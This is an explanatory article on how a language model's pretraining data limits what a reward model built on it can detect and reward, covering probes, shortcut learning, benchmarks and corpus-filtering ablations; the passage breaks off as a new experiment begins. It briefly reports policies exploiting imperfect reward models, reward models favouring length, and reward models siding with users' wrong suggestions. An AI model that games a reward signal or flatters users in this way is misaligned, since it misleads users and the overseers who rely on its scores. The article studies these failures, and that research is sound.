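# How pretraining data shapes what a reward model can detect and reward

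## What a reward model is and what it takes from pretraining

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score responses. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs one number meant to track how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, choose among candidate answers and filter data. A reward model's weights almost always start as those of an existing language model, called the backbone, which learned from trillions of words before being trained on any judgements of good and bad answers. That earlier text may strongly affect which qualities the finished reward model can detect (such as factual accuracy, correct code or good prose in Swahili) and which it favours.

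### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the method can use enormous amounts of it. Predicting a chemistry paper takes different knowledge from predicting a Python file or a quarrel on a football forum, and the network stores whatever helps it predict. But the objective has no term for truth or usefulness. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

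Post-training covers the later stages that turn the predictor into an assistant. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI, set the pattern. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

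Pretraining and post-training have since become less distinct. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which mixes in mathematics and code problems, instructions and worked reasoning before post-training starts. A backbone of this kind has already been trained on plenty of text that looks like an assistant's answers.

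### What a pretraining corpus contains

The Allen Institute published the data for Olmo 3, so we know in unusual detail what the model was pretrained on. The main pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, code from GitHub 6.89%, web pages about mathematics 2.56%, scientific preprints 0.86%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

Those shares resulted from many decisions. The team used a language classifier to keep only web pages containing English text. It sorted these into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality, then trained many tiny models on different mixtures to predict which proportions would do best on benchmarks. It also repeated scarce material. A pool of 137 billion tokens of code supplied 409 billion tokens of the mix, so an average piece of code appeared about three times. The positive examples used to train the quality classifier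 included chatbot conversations and instruction data, so a judgement about what good text looks like shaped the corpus well before anyone collected a preference label.

Most reward models start from backbones about which much less is known. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) counted the backbones behind the 30 best entries on one leaderboard in December 2024 and found that more than half came from Meta's Llama 3 family. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) graded 13 companies on five points about their training data: size, mix of languages, mix of subjects, outside access, and whether outsiders could replicate it. Eight companies earned no points. Meta earned one, for stating the size, as did Alibaba, whose Qwen models are also popular backbones. Only IBM earned all five. Researchers can therefore measure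 differences between a Llama-based reward model and a Qwen-based one, but they cannot look up which difference in the training data might be responsible.

### Building and training the reward model

In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns the hidden state, the vector of numbers by which the model represents a text internally, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers take that layer off and put a reward head in its place. Ouyang and colleagues did this to their fine-tuned model. The head is a small linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

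$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y) + b$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, *h* is the final hidden state, and *w* and *b* are the weights of the head. The head has a few thousand weights, while the backbone has billions. Training usually adjusts both.

The training material is preference data: pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The label can come from a person, from another language model or from an automatic check. The usual objective goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by comparing them two at a time. It converts two scores into the probability that the first response is the better one:

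$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's preference. Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller had preferred the other response, the probability would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability (about 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second), so training corrects the scores most when they disagree most with the labeller's preference.

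The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it. A single score means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

The loss also uses only which response won. If the winner was more accurate, longer and more polite, the label doesn't show which of these qualities made it win. Some makers of preference data try to rule out the wrong explanations in advance. *RightDiff* (2026) describes one open set of code pairs whose makers planted bugs in working programs, then removed giveaways such as comments mentioning the error, so that style alone would not reveal the better version.

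### Trillions of tokens against thousands of pairs

One of the other sets used in *RightDiff*, Skywork Reward Preference 80K, has about 80,000 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Other preference sets are similar in scale. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes widely used open sets of between about 44,000 and 273,000. If each Skywork pair had 1,000 tokens, an assumption made only to give a sense of scale, the whole set would have 80 million tokens, or one for every 74,000 in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Each label records a choice between two responses, which carries at most one bit, so all 80,000 labels fit into 10 kilobytes. By comparison, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 23.7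 terabytes.

The labels are noisy, too. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

The relative amounts of pretraining and later training do not prove their relative influence. A little training at the end can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. But later training also relies on what the model learned in pretraining. More than 96% of InstructGPT's post-training data was in English, yet the model still sometimes followed instructions in other languages, presumably because GPT-3 had learned those languages in pretraining. This was an informal observation about an assistant, and it applies to reward models only by analogy.

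### What reward models are for

The language model that developers train or select by means of the scores is called the policy. The simplest use of a reward model leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

If the reward model cannot see a factual error that separates two of the candidates, some other feature will decide between them.

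In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training also lowered the score by a penalty that grew as the policy drifted from its starting point, because a policy trained for a long time on an imperfect reward model's scores tends to find answers that score well without being good.

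A generative reward model writes out a judgement, often with its reasoning, while a standard one outputs only a number. The models in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) learn from written evaluations that set out criteria for the task, give a verdict on each criterion and end with a preference. Writing lets the backbone work through a problem before it gives a verdict, which may partly make up for what a single score misses, but generative reward models still start from pretrained weights, as other reward models do. Process reward models score a solution step by step, mostly in mathematics, so an error in the third line of a proof can lower that line's score.

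### How researchers test them

The best-known test, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs drawn from 23 datasets, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better response the higher score, so random guessing would score about 50%. Parts of the test have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. In the chat category, reward models built on all 40 backbones that Ahrabian and colleagues tried scored roughly 90 to 95%.

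*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, and most are unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | What marks a right response | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
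| Factuality | 475 | No invented or mistaken facts | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Small checking programs |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Majority vote, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as appropriate | Rubrics and human annotators |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Relied on how the wrong answers were made |
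| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | By hand |

Unlike the other domains, Ties uses prompts with several valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. A reward model does well if it scores every valid answer above every invalid one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the valid answers. The overall result is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. The factuality labels deserve some caution because they rest on agreement between two language models, with spot checks by people, and an error that both models share would be labeled as correct.

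Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-N sampling with 16 candidates. The correlation with reinforcement learning results was much weaker. Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from several backbones, and in some domains, including mathematics, the choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of preference data.

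### Detecting a quality and rewarding it

A reward model can fail a test item in two ways, which an accuracy figure does not distinguish. The hidden states for the correct and faulty responses may not differ in any way that a reward head could use, so the model cannot detect the quality being tested. Or they may differ in a usable way, but the score depends on something else, such as length or a confident tone.

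One less common design separates detection from reward. Besides their Bradley–Terry models, Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These models predict a separate score for each attribute. The researchers then searched for the weights that best combined the five scores into one, as measured on pairs held out from training. The five scores measure what the model detects, and the weights determine how each attribute affects the reward. A model might detect verbosity well, for example, while the weight on verbosity is positive, negative or zero. A Bradley–Terry model combines detection and reward in a single number, so they can't be examined separately.

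Developers can deliberately choose labels that train a reward model to reward flaws it can detect. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A reward model trained on the first set of labels could detect a harmful answer reliably and still score it above a refusal, and more knowledge in the backbone would not correct that. In a crude experiment along the same lines, Malik and colleagues flipped preferences in one of their training sets and got reward models that scored badly, although flipping a label removes nothing the backbone learned in pretraining.

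Pretraining could plausibly affect both what a reward model can detect and what it rewards. It affects detection through the information in the hidden states. It may affect reward when the labelled pairs fit two explanations equally well. For example, if the preferred responses in a dataset are both more accurate and longer, the model will learn to reward some mixture of accuracy and length, and its pretrained weights can influence that mixture.

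## How a pretrained representation limits what can be scored

The reward head's only input is the final hidden state of the response. The score can reflect a wrong date or a bug in a loop only if the flaw changes that vector in a way that a weighted sum can detect. Pretraining mostly determines how these vectors are arranged, so it sets the starting limits on what a reward model can score. Most experiments on this mechanism use backbones that are already pretrained and don't vary the pretraining corpus. They show how a representation limits a score, but the corpus's effect on the representation is usually inferred.

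### What a linear head can separate

The head's constant term cancels out of the score difference that the Bradley–Terry loss uses. If *h*⁺ is the hidden state for the preferred response and *h*⁻ the one for the rejected response, then

$$r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}) = w^{\top}(h^{+} - h^{-})$$

Suppose two answers give different years for the same treaty. If the backbone maps both to the same hidden state, the difference between the states is zero and every choice of *w* scores the answers equally. The model then gives the labeller's preference a probability of one half, and the loss on the pair stays at −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. The gradient for the head is proportional to that difference, so the pair doesn't change the head.

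Exact ties are rare, because changing even one token usually moves the hidden state a little. More often the difference exists but is small compared with the variation that comes from tone, topic and length. Suppose the scores of good and bad answers are independent and follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation σ and with means δ apart. The gap between a good score and a bad one then has mean δ and standard deviation √2σ, and the reward model ranks a pair correctly with probability

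$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At δ = 0.5σ this comes to 64%, and at δ = 2σ to 92%. With one right response against three wrong ones, as in most of RewardBench 2, the same two gaps would give about 39% and 82%. Real answers to one prompt are not fully independent. An odd prompt may raise or lower all its answers' scores together, and that shared part cancels within a pair, so the formula is too pessimistic if σ includes variation between prompts.

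The ratio δ/σ depends on *w*, and training looks for a *w* that makes it large. But the backbone sets a ceiling. If the hidden states of good and bad answers form two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance Σ, and their centres differ by Δμ, then the best ratio that any head can reach is

$$\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)_{\max} = \sqrt{\Delta\mu^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta\mu}$$

Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction that best separates two classes. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) tests for such a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers had the model attempt competition problems from the MATH dataset, averaged its hidden states over each solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. The classifier distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning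 with about 80% accuracy at every layer. The chat model's hidden states evidently held much information about mathematical correctness before any reward model training.

### Why the limit is soft

Training usually updates the backbone as well as the head, so the hidden states can change. If two responses have the same final hidden state, a head trained alone has to give them the same score. Updating the backbone can make the two states differ, because the responses contain different tokens and the gradient reaches the layers that process those tokens.

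Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a task that a model would learn little about from ordinary text. Each prompt described a graph, and the reward model had to tell whether a list of the graph's vertices formed a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. The reward models ranked 98% of pairs correctly on graphs they had not trained on. Pretraining is unlikely to have left a ready-made cycle detector in Pythia's last layer, so the reward models presumably learned most of this ability from the preference data.

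That task had favourable conditions, though: one rule, labels without errors and a training set devoted to nothing else. A general preference set spreads its pairs over thousands of subjects. Preference data can also teach a reward model a skill much more easily than a body of facts, because a rule learned on one graph applies to the next, whereas the date of each treaty has to be learned separately.

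Pretraining also affects how much a model can learn from a small training set. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 20 artificial datasets. When the training data contained no misleading cue, BERT and T5, two extensively pretrained models, learned the relevant grammar in all 20. An older kind of network that started with only pretrained word vectors learned it in 11. The networks also differed in architecture, so the gap may not be due to pretraining alone.

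### How one labelled pair changes the score of another

No preference set covers every response that a reward model will meet, so the reward model has to generalise. Razin and colleagues worked out how a single training pair changes the score of a response that is not in the training data. Call the unseen prompt and response x̄ and ȳ. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the change is

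$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar{x},\bar{y})^{\top}\,(h^{+} - h^{-})$$

where *g* is one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeller's preference. The rest is a similarity: the unseen response gains score if its hidden state lines up better with the preferred response's state than with the rejected one's. Its wording enters only through the hidden state.

Pretraining affects how a reward model generalizes from each label, as well as what the head can distinguish. For example, a training pair might contain two sorting programs, with the rejected one crashing on an empty list. If the backbone represents "crashes on unusual input" in much the same way across all programs, *h*⁺ − *h*⁻ will point partly in that direction, and training on this one label will also lower the scores of crashing programs unrelated to sorting. A backbone that has learned little about code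 may represent the pair mainly by surface features such as variable names, in which case training on the same label will mostly change how the reward model scores variable names.

The equation assumes that training adjusts only the head and leaves the hidden states fixed. If the backbone changes too, extra terms appear that depend on its architecture and are hard to interpret. The accompanying theorem on generalisation also assumes that every training response is a single token and that some head ranks all the training pairs correctly. With a small enough learning rate, the head then converges towards the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest margin, and it eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that this direction ranks correctly. These assumptions are restrictive, so experiments with trainable backbones tested whether the same pattern holds without them.

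In one experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained reward models to prefer agreement. These models ranked paraphrases of the responses perfectly. Implicit reward models, which compute a score from the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to a response, learned the original wordings equally well but ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. Their scores depended on the particular tokens, and training on one phrasing had moved the scores of equivalent phrasings in the wrong direction.

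The researchers also trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, with six backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models lost less accuracy than implicit ones when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. They had no such advantage when tested on mathematics and code instead of chat. Similarity between hidden states seems to help a reward model apply a learned preference to new wordings more reliably than to new subjects.

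### Why an easy cue beats a better one

The same arithmetic explains how a weakly represented quality can lose to a strongly represented one. Reduce the hidden state to two numbers, one for correctness and one for length. In every training pair the preferred answer is the correct one. In 80% of pairs it is also the longer one, and in the other 20% the shorter. Compare two backbones:

| | Correctness and length equally strong | Length twice as strong |
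|---|---|---|
| Difference within a pair (correctness, length) | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Average difference, preferred minus rejected | 1, 0.6 | 1, 1.2 |
| Score gap on a new pair whose correct answer is shorter | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | 1 − (1.2 × 2) = −1.4 |

If the head starts at zero, the first gradient step over the whole dataset sets its weights in proportion to the average difference. On a new pair whose correct answer is shorter, the first reward model scores the correct answer higher and the second scores the wrong one higher, even though both were trained on the same labels.

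More training would help the second. The exceptions produce the largest losses, and since correctness explains every label, the head would eventually rely on correctness alone. But reward-model training is often short. Ahrabian and colleagues, for example, trained their Bradley–Terry models for one pass through the preference data. If the longer answer won in every pair, more training on a frozen backbone would not correct the error, because no pair would penalize relying on length.

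Researchers call this shortcut learning, and Lovering and colleagues measured when it happens. Each of their datasets had a target feature, which always determined the right label, and a spurious feature, such as sentence length, which usually appeared with the target. They measured how easily a classifier could learn to detect each feature from a given starting point, and called this the feature's extractability. Then they varied the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appeared without the target.

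In a synthetic version with strings of numbers, the spurious cue was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is equally easy to detect, exceptions making up 0.1% of the data were enough for the network to ignore the cue. When the target was whether the first number matched the last, the network kept relying on the cue even with a large share of exceptions. The pretrained models showed the same pattern on English sentences. They needed fewer exceptions to ignore the cue when the target was easier to extract relative to it, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. The team did not manipulate extractability independently and noted that they had not shown it to be the cause.

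Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, also found that GPT-2 favoured features that were easier to extract when they trained it by reinforcement learning. For the model to rely on the target feature instead, exceptions had to make up 1%, 5% or 50% of the training prompts, depending on how hard the target was to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work in which image models sometimes relied on a feature linearly related to the labels over a more predictive one with a nonlinear relationship.

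*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length. It then replaced the correct answer with a padded version nearly three times as long. The oldest model, built on DeBERTa, performed at chance when the answers were similar in length, but preferred the correct answer at a high rate once it was padded. It could not judge the mathematics and had learned to favor longer answers. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their makers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Both the old and new models could easily detect length, and later training determined whether they rewarded it.

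### Three routes from the corpus to the score

A pretraining corpus can affect a reward model's scores by leaving out relevant knowledge, by producing features that are hard to extract, or by giving the model prior leanings, and each problem needs a different remedy.

A reward model lacks a fact when the pretraining corpus did not contain it, or contained it too rarely for the model to store it. The model's hidden states for the true and false answers may still differ, but the difference does not depend on which answer is true. More preference pairs help only if they cover the fact or teach a rule that implies it. Otherwise, the reward model needs a backbone with different pretraining or has to get the answer from an external source.

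A feature can also be present in a model's representation but hard to read from its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three chat models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They trained a linear classifier on the models' hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones, then compared its rankings with rankings based on the models' output, such as the probability a model gave to an answer or the probability that it called the answer true. The classifier ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than the output-based scores did, by a relative margin of 40% on average (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples.

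A linear classifier on the hidden state of a question and its answer has the same form as a reward head, so these results are directly relevant to reward modelling. They suggest that a reward head trained on correctness labels can use knowledge that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. One trained on general preference labels, which mix correctness with tone and length, may leave that knowledge unused.

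A backbone's existing biases matter when the preference labels are consistent with several ways of scoring, or provide too little evidence against one the backbone already favours. *LEVI* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, describes an earlier theoretical result that if a pretrained model already links an irrelevant feature to the task, fine-tuning on data without that link may not remove it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values that reward models favour to the log-probabilities of their pretrained backbones. Correcting such a bias requires preference pairs in which the favoured feature appears in the losing response, rather than more knowledge.

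### What a linear probe can show

Researchers often use linear probes to find out which route applies. They record hidden states for many texts, label each text (correct or incorrect, toxic or harmless) and fit a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden states. If the classifier is accurate on new texts, the hidden states carry information about the label in a form that a linear head could use.

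A linear classifier may do poorly on a model's representation because the information is missing or because it is present in a form the classifier cannot read (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). Information the classifier cannot read may still influence the model's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which vectors taken from inside a model steered its answers in 5 of 72 test settings where three decoding methods had failed to recover the answer.

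A probe may predict well for a trivial reason. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe on a model's hidden state that predicts, from the prompt alone, whether the program the model is about to write will pass its tests. Prompt length also predicts this better than chance, so the probe might only have measured length. To check, the researchers removed the part of each hidden-state dimension that prompt length could linearly explain, and compared the probe with a predictor that used length alone.

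A reward head can also learn the wrong distinction. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one that learned to tell human-written captions from model-written ones instead of good captions from bad. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, it tended to prefer the response labeled as worse. In the same paper, a probe on an earlier layer did better than one on the last layer at every backbone size, so a conventional reward head, which reads the last layer, may miss information available a few layers earlier.

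Even a well-designed probe does not show that the reward model uses the information the probe recovers. Lovering and colleagues give an example from work on BERT, where probes could recover who did what to whom in a sentence with over 90% accuracy. Yet a model fine-tuned from BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words.

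Testing for use takes an intervention. Fein and colleagues computed the average final hidden state for responses with a feature and for responses without it, and took the direction *p* from one average to the other, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every hidden state before the head read it:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

If the scores change, the head was using something along that direction. Removing the length direction cut the correlation between length and score for the DeBERTa reward model from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2. All five reward models had preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front, and removing the hedging direction reduced that preference. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

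This treatment did not cleanly fix sycophancy, meaning siding with the user. The test used only questions that a reward model got right unaided, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Missing knowledge cannot explain the failure, because their hidden states had supported the right choice before the suggestion was added. Removing the direction for agreement did not help without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

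A component's calculated contribution to the score may not predict how the score changes when the component's output is altered. The final hidden state is a sum of outputs from all the layers, so multiplying each output by *w* splits the score exactly into parts. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, did this for two reward models built on Llama, then swapped individual components' outputs between the preferred and rejected responses to measure how the score changed. The size of a component's part did not predict the effect of the swap, with average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03. Later layers respond to what earlier ones produce, and some can compensate for a change. *SAFER* (2025) instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks reward models' hidden states down into many separate features, to look for features related to safety.

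### What writing out a judgement adds

A standard reward model assesses a response in one pass through a fixed number of layers. That may be too few steps to check a long calculation, even if the backbone can do every part of it. A generative reward model can write down intermediate results, which gives it more steps of computation and lets every later token draw on those results.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers limited evidence of this inside the model. The researchers took hidden states from a run in which a model reasoned in writing and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which it had to answer at once. On average, 17% of these states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B, so some states formed during written reasoning held what the direct run needed.

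The gain comes from the reasoning, and giving the verdict in words doesn't help by itself. Some generative reward models only answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response is good, and the score is the probability of "Yes". In an ordinary language model, the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are again a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, so identical states still get identical scores. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about standard reward models also held for this kind.

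A model that reasons before grading still has to draw on what its backbone knows. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people mark 1,200 model responses to mathematics, reasoning and finance questions as correct or incorrect. They then had five language models grade the same responses. Each model reasoned before grading, and they took the majority grade from its five attempts. They split the results by whether the grading model had answered the question correctly itself. The table shows each model's agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

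| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Four of the five judges agreed much less with people on questions that the judges themselves had got wrong. Giving them a correct answer written by a person raised agreement again on the same questions, which suggests that they mostly lacked the answer, and that the difficulty of grading responses to hard questions mattered less. Letting GPT-4o consult its own earlier answer raised agreement only from 0.21 to 0.24 on questions it had got wrong. When it chose the better of two responses using its own answer as the reference, agreement was 0.78 on questions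 it had answered correctly and 0.14 on the others. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

These judges were prompted chat models that had not been trained as reward models, so applying the result to reward models is an inference. Many of the questions also required calculation, so the judges' failures included faulty reasoning as well as missing facts. The limit is stricter for purely factual questions. A generative reward model can reject a treaty date that falls before one of the signatories existed if its backbone learned when that signatory came into existence. But if two years are both plausible and the backbone learned nothing in pretraining about which is right, longer reasoning won't help the model choose between them.

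## What happens when the pretraining data itself is changed

The previous experiments used existing backbones, so researchers could only infer what the pretraining text had contributed. A direct test would pretrain several backbones on corpora that differ in one known respect, train a reward model from each on the same preference data, and compare which pairs they rank correctly. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. Several data ablations come close. In these, researchers change the corpus, pretrain a backbone on it, and measure what the backbone can recognise with a fine-tuned classifier, a linear probe or a set of questions. The results are causal evidence about backbones, but applying them to reward models is still an inference.

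### Filtering out toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on altered versions of two public corpora. C4 is a cleaned snapshot of web pages from 2019. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, code and medical papers. To vary toxicity, the team scored every document with Perspective API and dropped those above a chosen score. Perspective API is a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates text for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups.

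They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text, using three labelled datasets, and measured AUC on held-out examples. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. RewardBench measures something similar, but it compares two answers to the same prompt. The table's last column shows the average relative change in how often the model wrote toxic text when prompted, before any fine-tuning.

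| Pretraining corpus | Share kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, unfiltered | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | – |
| C4, light toxicity filter | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −9.0% |
| C4, medium filter | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −35.0% |
| C4, strict filter | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −52.1% |
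| C4, least toxic pages removed | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +15.6% |
| The Pile, unfiltered | 100% | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | – |
| The Pile, strict filter | 60.1% | 88.4 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 81.3 | −31.1% |

The strict filter on C4 halved toxic generation but made toxicity identification worse on all four tests, by very different amounts. The score fell by less than a point on ToxiGen, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on round 4 of DynaHate, a deliberately difficult set of hateful and harmless texts. This means that when given one hateful and one harmless text from that set, the classifier ranked them in the wrong order 15.8% of the time with the unfiltered backbone and 24.4% with the filtered one.

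Each corpus got only one pretraining run, so small differences mean little. The paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. The effect of the light filter is within that range, as is most of the gain from removing the least toxic pages. The 8.6-point drop on DynaHate is much larger, and the average identification score fell steadily on both corpora as the filter got stricter.

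A strict filter leaves less text of every kind, and that alone might have caused the drop. Longpre and colleagues' other ablations make this unlikely. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the Pile, barely changed average identification (+0.2%). Removing books, only 7% of the Pile, lowered it by 1.3%, and removing the general web crawl, 27% of the Pile, lowered it by 1.9%. These average changes are small, but books and web pages were also the sources with the most text that Perspective rated as toxic.

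Filtering for quality had a different effect. The team used a classifier that favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Its strictest setting removed more than half of C4, yet average identification rose by 1.8% and toxic generation by 9.6%. (A caption in the paper describes identification as decreasing, but the scores below it rise.) Toxic text is often well written. Books, for example, ranked high on predicted quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content, so a filter that favours bookish prose can leave much offensive text in place. Knowing that a developer "cleaned" a corpus therefore doesn't tell us whether the backbone got better or worse at recognising abuse.

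Longpre and colleagues also varied the age of the corpus, pretraining on versions of C4 collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned the models on five tasks with dated examples, such as identifying which outlet published a news article. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining corpus and the test data, and fine-tuning on examples from the same period as the test data did not remove the loss. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning data and the test data lowered scores by about 2.8 points.

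### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. They raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each mixture twice with different random seeds.

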